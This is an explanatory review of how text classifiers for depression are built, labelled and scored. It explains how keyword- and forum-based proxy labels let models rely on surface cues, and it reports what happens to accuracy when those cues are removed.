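# Why text classifiers for depression rely on surface cues and miss masked distress and ambiguous suicidal language

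## What depression classifiers read, what they predict and how they are scored

A depression classifier is a computer program that uses a person's writing or transcribed speech to estimate whether they are depressed. Such programs are meant to detect depression earlier. Many people with depression never seek professional help, or seek it only once their symptoms are severe, but a program could cheaply screen their messages, posts, diaries and recorded consultations. Published accuracy is often high, but it is harder to establish how much of it comes from what people say about their state and how much from incidental features of their wording. The distinction matters most for people who hide their distress and people whose remarks about suicide are ambiguous.

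### From a single post to a whole interview

Researchers give depression classifiers three kinds of task. The first is to label a single social media post. The second is to label a person from their posting history, which may include hundreds of posts over months. The third is to label a person from an interview transcript, as they were on the day of the interview.

Phiri, Makowa and colleagues, in *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, treat a single gloomy post as weak evidence of depression and give more weight to a run of them over weeks or months. A posting history can show such a run, but it contains only what the person chose to publish. Interviewers can ask questions, so sleep, appetite and mood may come up even if the person would never have raised them. The interview transcripts that researchers use most come from the Distress Analysis Interview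 Corpus (DAIC), a set of semi-structured English interviews in which a virtual agent asks the questions. Its standard subset, DAIC-WOZ, has 189 interviews.

### An episode, a score and a sad text

To diagnose a major depressive episode, DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks. The symptoms must be a change from how the person functioned before, and at least one must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. Researchers usually establish the diagnosis with the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM disorders (SCID). *User's Guide for the SCID-5-RV* (Williams et al., 2015) describes how a clinician or trained mental health professional works through the criteria, asks for examples and rates each symptom as absent, subthreshold or threshold. Low mood that has lasted only ten days, for example,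 is rated subthreshold because the criterion requires two weeks. The interviewer also has to judge whether a drug, a medication or another illness is causing the symptoms. The core research version takes 45 to 120 minutes, according to Columbia Psychiatry, and this length partly explains why large text datasets rarely include SCID diagnoses.

A symptom score is easier to collect. The PHQ-9 questionnaire has nine items, one for each DSM symptom of depression, and the respondent rates how often each has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Totals range from 0 to 27, and researchers commonly treat 10 or more as a positive screen. The PHQ-8, which the DAIC uses, omits the item on thoughts of death and self-harm, so its maximum is 24.

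Classifiers are judged against these questionnaires and interviews, which are called reference standards, but the two aren't interchangeable. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 caught 85% of the people whom semi-structured interviews diagnosed and correctly cleared 85% of the rest. In the 100 studies that *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) drew on, about 10% of 44,503 participants had major depression. Among 1,000 people with that prevalence, the cutoff would flag 85 of the 100 who are depressed and 135 of the 900 who are not. More than half the positives would be false, and the apparent number of cases would be over twice the real one. Köse and colleagues report that counting everyone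 who screens positive as a case overestimates prevalence by two to three times. A classifier that reproduced the PHQ-9 labels perfectly would still get the diagnosis wrong for 150 of the 1,000 people.

Sadness in a text is different from depression in its writer. A bereaved person may write a desperate paragraph without being in a depressive episode, and a person in an episode may write about football. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, warn that sentiment analysis tools, which score how positive or negative a text is, may confuse sadness with clinical depression. A classifier predicts whatever its labels recorded, and in much social media research the label is only a proxy for depression, such as membership of a depression forum.

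### Three families of classifier

The oldest classifiers count how often each word, or each category of words, occurs in a text. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a widely used dictionary, supplies categories such as negative emotion words and first-person pronouns. A linear model multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. Anyone can inspect those weights afterwards, which is an advantage, but plain word counts discard word order. "I am not depressed" and "I am depressed" differ only by the word "not", and "depressed" contributes the same amount to both.

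Fine-tuned transformers read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer such as BERT represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens, so "depressed" after "not" can be represented differently from "depressed" alone. Researchers take a model already trained on a vast amount of general text and fine-tune it on labelled examples to output a probability of depression or an estimated symptom score. Interviews and consultations are longer than the standard models accept. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026), a study of primary care visits, split transcripts into chunks of 128 tokens and averaged the chunks' representations into one for the whole document.

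Prompted large language models need no labelled examples. The input is an instruction followed by the text, and the output is more text, from which the researcher takes a number. The same primary care study prompted an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, to take the role of an experienced psychiatrist and return only a decimal between 0 (low risk) and 1 (high risk). *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had models fill in the PHQ-8 on an interviewee's behalf and varied the instruction. One version restricted the model to symptoms that the participant explicitly reported. Another invited it to use every available cue, including tone, word choice and the topics the participant avoided. The prompt can therefore specify whether tone should count as evidence, whereas in a word-count model this depends entirely on the training data.

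### Scoring the output

Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 200 writers, of whom 40 are depressed according to the reference standard. The classifier flags 30 people and is right about 20 of them. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Depressed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not depressed | 10 | 150 | 160 |

Accuracy is the share of all 200 decisions that are correct. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of depressed writers whom the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged writers who are depressed. The second column of results below is for a program that flags nobody.

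| Measure | Calculation | This classifier | Flags nobody |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | (20 + 150) / 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 20 / 40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Precision | 20 / 30 | 0.67 | undefined |
| Macro-F1 | (0.57 + 0.91) / 2 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| AUC | from pairs of writers | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | from all four cells | 0.49 | 0 |

The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). It is 0.57 for the depressed class and 0.91 for the non-depressed class. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, so the 40 depressed writers as a group count as much as the 160 others.

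AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed writer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-depressed writer, with ties counting half. Computing it normally requires the classifier's graded scores. If only the yes-or-no predictions in the matrix are available, AUC equals balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall (0.50) and specificity, the share of non-depressed writers whom the classifier correctly classifies as not depressed (150 / 160, or 0.94).

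The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells. With TP and TN for the correct positive and negative decisions and FP and FN for the wrong ones, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the flags carry no information about who is depressed. By convention, a program that flags nobody gets 0.

Real screening tools can also have high accuracy while missing most depressed people. In *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression*, a study of 676 South African patients with chronic illnesses, a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 classified 90.2% of patients correctly against the SCID but caught only 41.6% of those with depression. Labelling every patient as not depressed would have been 88.6% accurate. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a systematic review by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues,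 lists a text classifier with the same problem. In that 2024 study, de Hond and colleagues used emails from 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of them depressed. Accuracy was 92.5% and recall was 13%, while flagging no one would have been about 97% accurate. Another classifier in the review caught 97% of depressed participants but correctly cleared only 17% of the rest, because it flagged nearly everyone. Even so, Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* reports that a review of 47 social media studies found many that relied heavily on accuracy as their only measure despite imbalanced data.

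When a model outputs a severity score, researchers usually report the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual scores. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) reports errors of 3.55 to 3.85 points on the PHQ-8 for the strongest text-only models on the DAIC interviews. An error of that size can move someone with a score of 8 across the cutoff of 10.

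### The headline figure of 80%

Fisher and colleagues pooled 43 studies and found an accuracy of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.83). Pooled precision was 0.78, recall 0.76 and AUC 0.79, each from a different, smaller group of studies. Balanced accuracy, which could be calculated for 16 studies, was 0.71. This is well below 0.80 and about the same as the balanced accuracy of the invented classifier above, which misses half its cases.

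The studies that Fisher and colleagues reviewed all used adults' own words and took the depression label from a questionnaire, an interview or a clinical diagnosis. Fisher and colleagues required testing on data held out from training, except where a large language model classified the text directly. They left out studies that relied only on social media, partly because the labels there often come from the text itself. This exclusion probably matters a lot. When Phiri and colleagues pooled social media studies, the correlation between prediction and label was 0.47 in those that used a recognised measure of depression and 0.72 in those that did not.

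Where a study tried several models, the reviewers took the best one, which also pushes up the pooled estimate of 0.80. Choosing the best model and reporting its score on the same data tends to overstate its performance, especially in small samples, and the median dataset had only 210 texts. Levis and colleagues describe the same effect in earlier work on a postnatal depression scale, where choosing the best cutoff within samples of 100 people overstated sensitivity by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 1 point in samples of 1,000. The literature also relies heavily on one source, with 73 of the 129 results in the wider review using the DAIC or its derivatives. The pooled estimate includes only one result per dataset, so the DAIC doesn't dominate it, but the DAIC does dominate what researchers have learned about building these systems.

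Accuracy also varied widely between studies. It was 0.84 for structured clinical interviews, 0.75 for answers to open-ended questions and 0.70 for exchanges with therapists, though the last figure comes from only two studies. Fisher and colleagues tested possible explanations one at a time, and only the source of the text significantly predicted accuracy, accounting for 13.6% of the variation. They suggest that direct questions about mood produce clearer signals.

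It is unclear whether more sophisticated models do better. In Fisher and colleagues' data, dictionary-based features reached 0.86 in five studies and transformers 0.81 in eighteen. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in a stricter set of 15 models, which excluded public datasets such as the DAIC. Models built on learned numerical representations of text had a correlation with the label of 0.74, against 0.51 for those using traditional features. But three of the five models in the better group came from a single study, with 80 participants per model. Zhang and colleagues' overall correlation was 0.61, and their prediction interval for a new study ran from 0.14 (weak) to 0.85 (very strong).

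### Why a shortcut pays

A surface cue is a feature of the wording that a program can detect without understanding what the writer says about their state. Examples are a keyword such as "depressed" or "antidepressant", a gloomy tone, a word count and a fixed question. Surface cues can be useful because depressed people do sometimes write that they are depressed. A cue becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but not in some other data.

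Suppose a test set has 100 depressed and 100 control texts, and one keyword occurs in 90% of the depressed texts and 5% of the controls. A rule that flags only the texts containing that keyword classifies 90 depressed texts and 95 controls correctly. Its accuracy is 92.5%, well above the pooled figure for published systems. Its recall is 0.90, its precision 0.95 and its Matthews correlation 0.85, so switching to a better metric does not reveal that the rule relies on a single keyword. The rule misses all ten depressed writers who don't use the word.

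Training pushes a model towards such a rule. In a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as independent evidence, the keyword multiplies the odds of depression by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. A subtler expression that occurs in 40% of depressed texts and 30% of controls multiplies them by 1.33. About ten such expressions would have to appear in the same text to equal the keyword. Once a model uses the keyword, it misclassifies only 15 of the 200 texts, so it has only those errors from which to learn anything else.

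A test set from the same source as the training data has the same link between word and label, so the rule scores well on it. The rule does worse where that link is weaker. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, and only 30% of the depressed people use the keyword, while 5% of the others still do. The rule now finds 30 depressed people, misses 70 and raises 45 false alarms. Its accuracy is 88.5%, which looks respectable but is slightly below the 90% achieved by flagging nobody.

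## How labels taken from keywords and communities put the answer into the text

Real datasets often link a keyword to the label, as in the last example. Researchers usually create these links by accident when they decide whom to count as depressed. Few teams can assess thousands of people, so most use a proxy label, such as a post in a depression forum or the sentence "I was diagnosed with depression". The proxy tends to come from the same writing that the classifier will read, and the words the researchers searched for are then bound to be common among the positives.

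Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, estimate that about 75% of datasets rely on weak supervision, meaning labels from forum membership, self-disclosure keywords or crowd workers. They take this figure from two earlier papers on multimodal diagnosis rather than from the 67 studies in their own meta-analysis, but their own count is consistent with it. Human annotation, some of it semi-automated, supplied 76.5% of the labels, questionnaires 10.3%, clinical assessments 7.4% and statements of diagnosis 5.9%. They also report that models trained on questionnaire or clinical labels performed significantly worse, but the t statistic they print (−0.12) is far too small for their p-value (below 0.001), so the size of that gap is unclear.

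### Matching "I was diagnosed with depression"

Several later datasets copy a procedure from *SMHD* (Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues, 2018). A program searched Reddit for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with", then looked for the name of a condition, a synonym or a common misspelling within 40 characters. It discarded people who also matched a negative pattern, such as "I was never clinically diagnosed". The researchers read 500 matches to the diagnosis phrases and found 18 false positives, a precision of 96.4%. Most errors in a later check came from people who named two conditions in one sentence but reported a diagnosis of only one.

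That precision measures whether a post claims a diagnosis, not whether the claim is true or whether the person was depressed when they wrote their other posts, which may date from any time between 2006 and 2017. In *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017) used a similar method to find 9,210 Reddit users who claimed a diagnosis. Annotators confirmed that the posts contained these claims, but the researchers acknowledge that they had no way to verify whether the claims were true.

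Everyone in the positive class was selected for having written a diagnosis phrase close to the word "depression" or a synonym. If that post stays in the data, a classifier only has to find it. Cohan and colleagues therefore deleted every post that was in a mental health forum or contained a mental health term, for both groups. Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) do the same with newer Reddit data in *MindSET*, because they think the task would otherwise be trivial. *ReDepress* (2025) requires both a post in r/depression and a match to a diagnosis pattern as proxies for depression. It used GPT-4o to lengthen the list of patterns and two Llama models to remove false matches.

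Choosing controls is harder. Cohan and colleagues found that diagnosed users were more likely than others to use terms such as "depressed" in almost every forum, including r/politics, so they excluded any potential control who had ever used one of these terms. A man without depression who once wrote that a film had left him depressed could not be a control. The study therefore compares people who have announced a diagnosis with people who never mention mental health in public, a narrower group than people without depression.

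Matching controls to diagnosed users can reduce differences in topic. Each control in SMHD had posted in at least one of the same forums as the diagnosed user and had between half and twice as many posts. Yates and colleagues matched forums more closely, choosing the 12 controls whose posts were spread across forums most similarly to the diagnosed user's. But some surface cues remain. In MindSET, after matching and cleaning, texts by people with depression average 76 words and those by controls 51, so length alone gives some information about the label.

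### Collecting posts from a depression forum

An even simpler method is to label every post in a depression forum as positive. The posts may not share any particular word, but they do share a subject, because people go there to discuss depression, its symptoms and its treatment. The controls come from forums about something else, so a classifier can succeed by telling the subjects apart.

*A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) includes a general mental disorder dataset whose positive posts came from forums on depression, anxiety, ADHD and other conditions. The control posts came mainly from r/politics, r/sports, r/bicycletouring and r/confidence. Links appeared in 26.1% of control posts and 3.0% of mental health posts. The average mental health post had 36.3 pronouns and the average control post 11.6. Mental health posts were also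 about 50% longer, but that explains only a small part of the threefold difference in pronouns. A program could classify many of these posts correctly by checking for links and counting pronouns.

The best model reached an F1 of 99.54% on held-out posts from the same forums, and 95.96% on posts from forums that it had not seen in training. The second result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because the new controls came from r/travel and r/geopolitics and the new positives from forums such as r/SocialAnxiety and r/offmychest, so the two classes still differed in whether people were writing about personal troubles. Hasan and Saquer argue, for a related dataset, that mixing several control topics prevents such confounds. Mixing does stop a model from relying on the vocabulary of a single topic such as cycling, but most of the control forums in that dataset are places where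 people rarely write about their own feelings.

The human check of the labels also doesn't show whether a post's writer is ill. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly, with kappa scores above 0.94 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but they were judging what each post was about. They had to mark a post as "mental disorder" if it explicitly mentioned mental illness, emotional disturbance or a diagnosis, and as "control" if it was about general topics such as hobbies, politics or sports.

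Some teams choose control posts that more closely resemble the depression posts. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a dataset that takes its positive examples from r/depression and its negative examples from r/AdviceForTeens, where posts about feelings are common. The team also deleted the forums' names from the text. This is a fairer contrast than using posts about cycling, but a desperate post by a depressed teenager in the advice forum counts as negative, and a classifier may learn to recognise teenagers instead of depression.

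Forum labels are also wrong for many individual posts. *Data set creation and empirical analysis for detecting signs of depression* (2022) describes how two domain experts relabelled posts from mental health forums one by one. Their rules put a post in the "not depressed" class if it expressed only a momentary feeling, asked about medication or sought help for a friend. A forum label would count all of these as depressed. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist reviewed 1,484 Reddit posts and marked the sentences that supported or contradicted each DSM-5 symptom. This makes it much clearer what a post expresses, but the psychologist never assessed the writers.

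Pirina and Çöltekin (2018), in *Identifying depression on Reddit*, measured how much the choice of controls matters. They trained the same type of linear model, which counts sequences of characters and words, on several pairs of sources with 400 posts in each class. They tested each model on held-out posts from the same pair of sources, then on a more realistic test set. The positives in that set were posts in unrelated forums by people who had reported a diagnosis, written within a month of the report. The controls were other people's posts in those forums.

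| Positive posts in training | Control posts in training | F1, same sources | F1, realistic test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Depression forum | Breast cancer forum | 98.6 | 56.9 |
| Depression forum | Family and friendship forums | 92.3 | 55.6 |
| Depression forum | Other people's posts in unrelated forums | 91.8 | 56.5 |
| Diagnosed people's posts in unrelated forums | Other people's posts in the same forums | 68.1 | 67.5 |

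The classes were the same size and the models' precision and recall were roughly equal, so an F1 of 56 means getting about 56% of posts right, where guessing would get 50%. Nearly everything the first three models had learned was about the forums. The fourth model's lower score in training predicted its later performance much better. Its 68% may understate what is possible, because Pirina and Çöltekin didn't check the diagnosis statements by hand and a single post reveals little about its writer. But the test set was the same for all four models, so its noise can't explain why three did so much worse than the fourth.

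### Searching for the word "depression"

People who use a depression keyword in a post aren't always talking about themselves. In *Characterizing Depression Issues on Sina Weibo*, Tian, Batterham and colleagues (2018) collected more than 394 million posts from the Chinese social network and found 58,897 that contained the word for depression. They read 1,000 of these. About 20% shared medical information, 15.8% were philosophical thoughts on life and 10.1% sought help. Another 15% were news, advertisements or posts that the researchers couldn't classify. In the remaining 39% or so, people disclosed their own depression, which was the most common theme.

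If the negative examples are ordinary posts without the keyword, a classifier can separate the two classes just by checking for the keyword. Tian and colleagues instead labelled 5,000 of the keyword posts by hand and trained a model to separate disclosures from the rest. Both classes contained the keyword, so the model could not rely on its presence, and its accuracy was 86%. Neither kind of dataset includes people who describe depression without naming it.

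Few studies directly compare a keyword label with a proper measure of depression in the same people. One is *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 1,450 adults, who completed nine mental health questionnaires, including the Zung depression scale, and shared their Twitter accounts. After excluding people who failed an attention check or had too few usable tweets, they analysed 1,006. They counted LIWC word categories in each person's Twitter activity over the previous year and trained two classifiers of the same type on those counts. They labelled participants as depressed for the first classifier if their Zung score was above 50, and for the second if at least one of their posts matched the pattern "depress*", which covers "depressed", "depression" and "depressing".

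The pattern matched on about 2% of the days on which people tweeted, yet it marked 44% of participants as depressed. A rule that needs only one match will eventually mark most people who tweet a lot. If each day of tweeting had an independent 2% chance of a match, someone who tweeted on 10 days would have an 18% chance of at least one match, and someone who tweeted on 100 days would have an 87% chance.

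The model using the keyword label classified 83.6% of participants correctly, with an AUC of 0.83. The model using the questionnaire label classified 57% correctly, with an AUC of 0.57. Recall was 77% with the keyword label and 52% with the questionnaire label, and specificity was 89% and 63%, respectively. Only half of the people labeled as depressed by the keyword met the questionnaire's cutoff.

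Before training, Kelley and colleagues had deleted the days that contained the keyword, so the first model wasn't just finding the word. They conclude that people who discuss depression on Twitter write differently in general, whether or not they are depressed. Posting volume is another possible explanation, because the label favours people who post often. If frequent posters also have distinctive word counts, a model could predict the label partly from those counts. Either way, deleting the keyword after using it to choose the positives doesn't make the label a measure of depression.

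In their main analysis, which predicted depression scores rather than a yes-or-no label, word counts explained only 2.5% of the variation between people (R² = 0.025, a correlation of 0.16). Age and gender explained slightly more. The model wasn't specific to depression either. Although it was trained on depression scores, it explained more of the variation in generalised anxiety (4.1%) and in schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia (3.5%).

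These results probably underestimate what is possible. LIWC counts are crude, some participants had written very little, and a questionnaire about present symptoms is an imperfect match for a year of posts. In the quarter of participants with the most data, the explained variation rose to 4.3%, still far too little to judge an individual. Kelley and colleagues also point out that someone who announces a diagnosis on Twitter isn't trying to conceal it and probably isn't among the undiagnosed people screening is meant to find.

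### Paying crowd workers

Annotators can recognise quotations and jokes that a search pattern would miss. But they see only the text, and gloomy wording can mislead them as easily as it misleads a classifier. PRIMATE, a dataset of 2,003 posts from r/depression_help, illustrates this problem. Five crowd workers marked which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms each post contained, and mental health professionals did some quality control. Reported agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.67, which rose to 0.85 after the professionals became involved.

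Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024) found in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* that larger language models were no better than a small one, DistilBERT, at detecting loss of interest or pleasure. Because this is one of the two core symptoms of depression, they checked the labels. Sirts, a practising clinical psychology intern, reread 170 posts and judged each by two standards. A post "mentioned" the symptom if the writer talked about it, as in "I have no drive to do anything". It was "answerable" only if it gave clear evidence of a loss, for example that the writer used to enjoy browsing the internet and no longer did.

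Her labels hardly agreed with the original ones, with a kappa of 0.09 for "mentioned" and 0.03 for "answerable". Of the posts that crowd workers had marked as showing loss of interest, she found that only 27% mentioned it and 9% gave clear evidence of it. Many of the others described something closer to inner tension. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing another person. DistilBERT, trained on the crowd workers' labels, matched her "mentioned" labels slightly better than the crowd workers did, with an F1 of 0.42 against 0.37.

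This result calls for caution because only one person relabelled the posts, loss of interest is hard to define, and the other eight symptoms may have better labels. The team also chose posts on which DistilBERT had made at least one mistake, but this matters less because 170 of the 200 posts in the validation set met that condition. If most positive labels for a symptom are wrong, a model can score well against them only by learning what misled the annotators.

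### Asking a language model to label posts

Language models now do some of the labeling that crowd workers used to do. For *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) collected public Bluesky posts containing a term from a list related to suicide or mental health. They then used Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, to label each post 1 or 0. One set of labels was for suicidal ideation and the other for disclosure of the writer's own mental health problems. Because the posts were filtered before they were labeled, those in both classes contain a listed term. The controls therefore include much of what people say about mental health when they aren't describing themselves, which makes them a harder and more useful contrast than posts about sport.

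Two annotators independently checked a sample from each dataset and resolved their disagreements:

| | Suicidal ideation | Mental health disclosure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts checked | 276 | 250 |
| Correctly labelled positive | 36 | 42 |
| Wrongly labelled positive | 2 | 110 |
| Missed | 29 | 1 |
| Correctly labelled negative | 209 | 97 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.276 |
| Recall | 0.554 | 0.977 |

For mental health, the model labelled 61% of the sample positive, while the annotators accepted only 17%. The false positives included awareness campaigns, comments on public figures, messages of support to other people, and metaphorical uses of words such as "depressing" and "panic". For suicidal ideation, the model missed short posts, indirect wishes to be dead, statements that depended on a quotation or other context, and ambiguous expressions of despair. It seems to have applied the mental health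 label because certain words were present, and it may have missed suicidal ideation because such words were absent.

The recall of 0.554 needs adjusting because Llama labelled 26% of the whole suicide dataset positive but only 14% of the checked sample. If the checked posts were otherwise a random selection, reweighting them to match the full dataset raises recall to about 0.73, which would still mean missing roughly a quarter of the cases. The mental health figures are weaker for a different reason. The annotators had no clinical training, their agreement before discussion was moderate (kappa 0.595), and their rules counted unclear posts as negative, which made false positives more likely.

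Chhetri and colleagues then trained classifiers on Llama's labels. The best mental health classifier reached an F1 of 0.905 against those labels, but the labels themselves scored only 0.431 against the annotators. The 0.905 measures how well the classifier imitated Llama, so a reader who saw only that figure could not tell that nearly three-quarters of the positive labels in the checked sample were wrong.

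### Do human and automatic labels reward different features?

If automatic procedures put keywords into the positive class, lexical features should help more on automatically labelled data than on data labelled by people. Hassan (2026) tested this in *The Divergence Hypothesis* on four English datasets totalling 12,906 posts. Hassan divided the features into a lexical channel with 500 sequences of three to five characters, a syntactic channel with six features derived mostly from parts of speech, and a style channel with 154 features such as sentence rhythm, punctuation and word categories. Linear classifiers then used each channel alone and in combination.

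Adding lexical features to style features lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.072 on the two human-labelled datasets (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.092), but raised it by an average of 0.020 on the two automatically labelled datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Lexical | Style | Both | Change from style alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dreaddit | Human | 0.634 | 0.739 | 0.679 | −0.060 |
| Twitter-gold | Human | 0.661 | 0.701 | 0.617 | −0.084 |
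| Twitter-auto | Automatic | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.567 | +0.063 |
| Reddit-combi | Automatic | 0.611 | 0.681 | 0.658 | −0.023 |

Hassan also proposes a single number for the gap, the Degree of Divergence. With F for macro-F1, h and a for human and automatic labels, and S and L for the structural channels (syntax and style together) and the lexical channel, it is

[F_h(S) − F_h(L)] − [F_a(S) − F_a(L)].

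A positive value means structure has a bigger advantage over vocabulary on human labels. The estimate was 0.037, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.065.

The evidence for this plausible idea is weak. The task is to detect stress, and none of the datasets has a reference standard for depression. Twitter-auto labels posts as positive if the user reported a diagnosis of depression, PTSD or anxiety, regardless of the post's content. Of the two automatically labelled datasets, lexical features helped on Twitter-auto and hurt on Reddit-combi, so the average gain of 0.020 does not describe the result on either. The comparison is also largely between two ways of representing vocabulary, because 110 of the 154 "style" features are counts from word lists, covering categories such as emotion and social processes.

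The drop may also have more to do with how Hassan fitted the models than with who labelled the posts. On Twitter-gold, the combined model did worse than either channel alone, which suggests that it used the available information badly. When the models also included the syntactic channel, adding lexical features changed macro-F1 by no more than 0.001 on any dataset. Hassan fitted those models with a different method, which discards most weak features. If words interfered with the judgement of distress, changing the fitting method should not make the effect disappear.

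The confidence intervals come from resampling posts within the same four datasets, so they don't reflect how much the result might change with other datasets. A separate permutation test of whether the observed ranking of channels could arise by chance gave p = 0.092, or 0.166 after correction for multiple tests. Hassan reports this but gives more weight to the intervals.

Hassan's best evidence is a comparison within Twitter, which rules out differences between Reddit and Twitter as an explanation. In that comparison, the advantage of style features over lexical features was 0.058 larger on human labels (0.031 to 0.086). But Hassan had removed stress keywords from the human-labelled Twitter posts, which could make lexical features less useful regardless of who labelled the posts. As Hassan acknowledges, a proper test would need both kinds of label on data from the same platform.

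## What happens to accuracy when the keywords are removed

If keywords enter the data along with the labels, researchers can test how much a classifier relies on them by removing them and scoring it again. They have done this in at least four ways. Suppose a woman writes in a cooking forum, "My doctor put me on antidepressants in March. I still can't get up before noon, and cooking feels pointless." Removing keywords deletes "antidepressants" but leaves a sentence that is still clearly about medication. Removing sentences that contain keywords deletes the whole first sentence. Withholding forums removes everything she wrote in r/depression, with or without keywords, but keeps this post because it is in a cooking forum. Researchers using the fourth method leave the text unchanged and score the classifier only on posts without keywords, so they exclude hers.

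Researchers also differ in whether they retrain the classifier on the reduced text. Testing without retraining measures how accurate an existing classifier is when the keywords are missing, whereas testing after retraining measures how well the remaining text predicts the label.

### Withholding the depression forums

In the best-known experiment, Wolohan, Hiraga and colleagues (2018) tested whether a program could recognise depressed people when they were talking about something else. Most classifiers at the time still learned from text that included open discussion of depression. For *Detecting Linguistic Traces of Depression in Topic-Restricted Text*, they counted 4,947 Reddit users as depressed because they had started a thread in r/depression, and used 7,159 users who had started one in r/AskReddit as controls. They collected everything these 12,106 people had posted, excluded posts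 from 17 forums related to depression, including r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth, and dropped anyone with too little text left.

Their best classifier was a linear model that combined LIWC categories with counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences. With all the forums included, it was 81.8% accurate and had an F1 of 0.729. When the researchers trained and tested it without the 17 forums, accuracy fell to 78.7% and F1 to 0.681.

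The 3.1-point loss in accuracy understates the classifier's decline because the sample also changed. Withholding the depression forums removed 623 depressed users, who had written too little elsewhere, but only six controls. Controls therefore rose from 59.1% of the sample (7,159 of 12,106) to 62.3% (7,153 of 11,477), and a program that labels everyone a control would have those same accuracies. The classifier was 22.7 points more accurate than that program with the forums and 16.4 points more accurate without them, so it lost about 28% of its advantage.

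Wolohan and colleagues also took the model trained on all topics and tested it on the data without the depression forums. This comes closest to what would happen if someone deployed an ordinary classifier among people who don't discuss depression. Accuracy was 78.0%, but F1 fell to 0.648. The accuracy, the F1 and the class sizes together are enough to estimate how many people each version missed, assuming that the test data had the same share of depressed users as the whole sample:

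| Training text | Test text | Accuracy | F1 | Estimated recall | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All forums | All forums | 81.8% | 0.729 | 60% | 97% |
| All forums | Depression forums withheld | 78.0% | 0.648 | 54% | 93% |
| Depression forums withheld | Depression forums withheld | 78.7% | 0.681 | 60% | 90% |

The estimates imply balanced accuracies within 0.002 of the AUCs that Wolohan and colleagues report, so the estimates are probably close. The model trained on all topics found 60% of the depressed users when it had their posts from depression forums and 54% when it did not. Retraining brought recall back to 60%, but the retrained model wrongly flagged 10% of controls, compared with 3% in the original test.

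This experiment removes other differences in language along with the keywords, and it leaves some keywords in. People write differently in depression forums, and outside those forums the gap between depressed users and controls in their use of sadness words shrank by more than half, judging by the midpoints of the reported intervals. Keywords remain because a post that mentions antidepressants in r/AskReddit, for example, stays in the data. Wolohan and colleagues meant the restricted data to approximate people who hide their depression because of stigma, but everyone in the depressed group had started a thread in r/depression. Even on other subjects, they may write differently from people who never mention depression at all.

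### Deleting words and sentences

In recent experiments, deleting individual words lowered classifiers' scores by anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.09 on average. The smallest losses were on posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected posts from Weibo communities devoted to seven conditions, including depression, and from the ordinary timelines of people found through those communities. For each condition, a linear model based on word frequencies separated these users from controls. Deleting condition names and clinical terms lowered the average macro-F1 from 0.953 to 0.936 on community posts and from 0.842 to 0.833 on timelines. Nearly all of this loss came from deleting the condition names.

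For depression alone, removing the keywords lowered the score even less, from 0.956 to 0.952 on community posts and from 0.789 to 0.783 on timelines. With the keywords left in, the score was 0.167 lower on timelines than on community posts, a gap about forty times as large as the drop from removing the keywords from community posts. Other differences between the two sources may explain some of that gap, but it suggests that the subject of a conversation helps this kind of model far more than any short list of words. The choice of controls could add to the effect. Jin and colleagues found them by searching for 20 everyday terms such as "breakfast", "shopping" and "hot pot", so a model that counts words may identify the controls partly by words about food and shopping.

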